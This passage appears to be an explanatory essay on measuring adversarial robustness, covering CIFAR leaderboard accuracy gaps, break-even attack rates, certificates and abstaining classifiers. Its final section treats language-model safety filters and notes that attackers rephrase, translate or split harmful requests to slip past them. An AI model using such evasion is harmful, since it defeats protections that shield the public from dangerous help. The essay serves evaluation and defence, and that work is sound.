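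The averages also include some unusual models. Four of the 98 on the main CIFAR-10 list have a robust accuracy below 2%, so they have almost no robustness. The small certified network described in the first section has a clean accuracy 54.8 points below that of the best undefended model, and it alone adds almost half a point to the average loss.

The ten most robust models on that list are on average 5.9 points less accurate than the best undefended model, half the average gap for the whole list. The most robust networks are therefore also among the most accurate. This does not rule out a trade-off, because they are mostly large networks trained on a great deal of data, and size and data improve both standard and robust accuracy. A trade-off would show up only among classifiers that were otherwise as good as their size and data allow.

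The smallest loss of accuracy on the list is 4.27 points. Bunzel attributes it to MixedNUTS, but that method's accuracy on the leaderboard is 95.19%, a loss of 4.31 points. The 4.27 figure fits Adaptive Smoothing, an earlier combination of two networks, whose accuracy is 95.23%.

The choice of reference also changes how common attacks must be before a robust classifier makes fewer mistakes overall. The table applies the attack-frequency formula, on the assumption that an attacker can make the best undefended classifier wrong on every picture.

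| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Break-even against the leaderboard's undefended network | Break-even against the best undefended classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 15% | 22% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 1.5% | 7.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | 95.19% | 69.71% | 0% | 5.8% |
| Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% | 0% | 4.8% |

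The last two classifiers make fewer mistakes than the leaderboard's undefended network even if nobody attacks. They make fewer than the best undefended classifier only if an attacker targets more than about one picture in twenty. A fairly low rate of attack therefore now justifies the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the loss is still too large for that on CIFAR-100. There, the network with the highest AutoAttack score in *VanillaBench* has a standard accuracy of 75.13%, 21 points below the best undefended model, and withstands the attack on only 44.78% of pictures.

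### What a pair of figures promises

Suppose a developer reports a standard accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. If both figures were exact, the classifier would have a 93.68% chance of correctly classifying a picture drawn at random from the distribution that produced the test set. It would have a 73.71% chance of classifying the picture correctly both unchanged and under every change of at most 8 steps per colour value.

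Both figures are estimates from 10,000 test pictures, so chance could move the second by almost a point in either direction. The uncertainty is larger for smaller samples. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses a quarter of the test pictures and leaves out one of AutoAttack's four attacks, and its robust accuracies are about half a point above the leaderboard's.

The second figure is also only an upper estimate, because an attack that nobody has tried could still lower it.

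The guarantee covers only one set of perturbations, which doesn't include rotations, stickers placed in the scene, or larger changes to fewer pixels. Robustness in one norm only partly carries over to another. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points between norms across ten networks from the l-infinity leaderboard.

It also covers only one distribution. If the pictures come from a different camera or show the objects in unfamiliar settings, both accuracies may be lower, and we can't tell from the original test by how much.

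Average robust accuracy is a poor guide to robustness on any particular class. A network could fail under attack on every cat and every dog, withstand attacks on 92% of pictures in the other eight classes, and still have a robust accuracy of about 74%. The overall figure would give a false sense of safety to anyone who needed to recognise cats.

A user who receives an answer also can't tell whether the picture is among the 73.71% that are safe, because checking that requires the true label. A robust accuracy of 73.71% is an impressive result for a network, but a poor defence against an attacker who can keep trying. Attackers can often choose which picture to start from, and if one random picture in four is vulnerable and they need only one success, ten random pictures are enough in about 95% of cases.

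### Proven and attacked accuracy

A certificate would give a lower bound on robust accuracy instead of an upper estimate, but only one network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a stated proof at 8/255. That network, a small one from 2020, has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%. The leading network withstands AutoAttack on 73.71% of images.

The certified network's guaranteed accuracy is much lower, but apart from sampling uncertainty, no attack within the budget can push its accuracy below that figure. The leading network is probably about 40 points more robust, but the evidence for this is only empirical. RobustBench doesn't rank networks by certificates, so comparing these two networks doesn't show how much certified training has improved since 2020.

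The higher certified accuracies reported by Prach and Lampert and by Hu, Leino and colleagues are for a different norm and an unusually small budget, so they aren't comparable to either of these figures.

A certificate does help with one of the earlier problems, because a user can compute it for a new picture without knowing the label. If it covers the altered picture the user received, it guarantees that tampering within the budget did not change the answer. A certified answer can still be wrong, so the user also needs to know how often that happens, which certified accuracy does not measure.

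### Classifiers that may decline to answer

A classifier that may abstain can pass doubtful cases to a person. But one that always abstains is useless, even though it never gives a wrong answer, with or without an attack, because it is a constant classifier that responds to every input with "don't know".

Evaluations should therefore report both the share of unaltered inputs on which the classifier abstains and the share on which an attacker can obtain a wrong answer. The striped example shows how one can be traded for the other. With ten stripes and a budget of 0.01, the Bayes classifier, which never abstains, has a robust error of 18%.

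Now let the classifier abstain within a distance $w$ of each border, where $w$ is at most 0.01. To obtain a wrong answer, the attacker must carry an input across the border and out of the strip on the far side. That is possible only for inputs within $0.01-w$ of the border. Counting both sides of all nine borders,

$$\text{abstentions}=18w,\qquad \text{wrong answers under attack}=18\,(0.01-w)$$

The rate of wrong answers under attack and the rate of abstention on ordinary inputs always add up to 18%. With $w=0.005$, each is 9%. With $w=0.01$, the attacker can't obtain any wrong answers, but the classifier abstains on 18% of ordinary inputs. Abstention replaces possible mistakes with certain refusals, which is worthwhile if a mistake under attack is serious and a person can handle the refusals.

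An attacker can also force the classifier to abstain. With $w=0.01$, the attacker can push every input within 0.02 of a border into a strip, so the classifier abstains on 36% of inputs, twice as many as without an attack. This may be tolerable where abstaining only causes delay. If the classifier steers a vehicle, a forced abstention may be as bad as a wrong answer and should count as an error. The original definition of robust error then applies again, and abstaining no longer helps.

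### Filters that block harmful requests

Developers of language models use filters to stop requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for making weapons. Such a filter is a classifier with two labels, "block" and "allow". An attacker rewrites a harmful request until the filter allows it. A filter that blocks everything is perfectly robust but makes the model useless, while one that allows everything never obstructs a legitimate user but offers no protection.

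An overall error rate hides both failures, as it did for malicious files. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, including 1,000 harmful ones that attackers have disguised. A filter that allows everything has an error rate of only 0.1%. The table compares this filter with two imaginary filters and with one that blocks everything.

| Filter | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Overall error |
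|---|---|---|---|
| Allows everything | 1,000 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 0.1% |
| Lenient | 50 (5%) | 999 (0.1%) | 0.1% |
| Strict | 10 (1%) | 49,950 (5%) | 5.0% |
| Blocks everything | 0 (0%) | 999,000 (100%) | 99.9% |

The lenient filter stops 95% of the attacks and has almost the same overall error as no filter. The strict one misses 40 fewer harmful requests but blocks about 49,000 more harmless ones. Which is better depends on how much harm a single missed request can do. Readers can judge which filter is better from the two percentages, but not from the overall error.

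The two percentages must come from the same version of the filter at the same setting. Otherwise a developer could combine the rate of missed attacks from a strict version with the rate of wrongful blocks from a lenient one, and describe a filter that doesn't exist. The two rates also require different test data. Developers should measure wrongful blocks on a sample of what real users ask, including legitimate questions on sensitive subjects, where mistakes are most likely. They should measure missed attacks on attempts by people who are trying hard to get through.

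Image benchmarks state which changes are allowed, such as up to 8 steps per colour value, but text requests have no such stated set. An attacker can rephrase a request, translate it or spread it over several messages, and no norm measures how far the result is from the original. A certificate for a small set of changes, such as swapping a few words, would not cover most of these attacks. The rate of missed attacks reflects only the kinds of attack that the testers tried, so it is a lower estimate of the filter's robust error on harmful requests.
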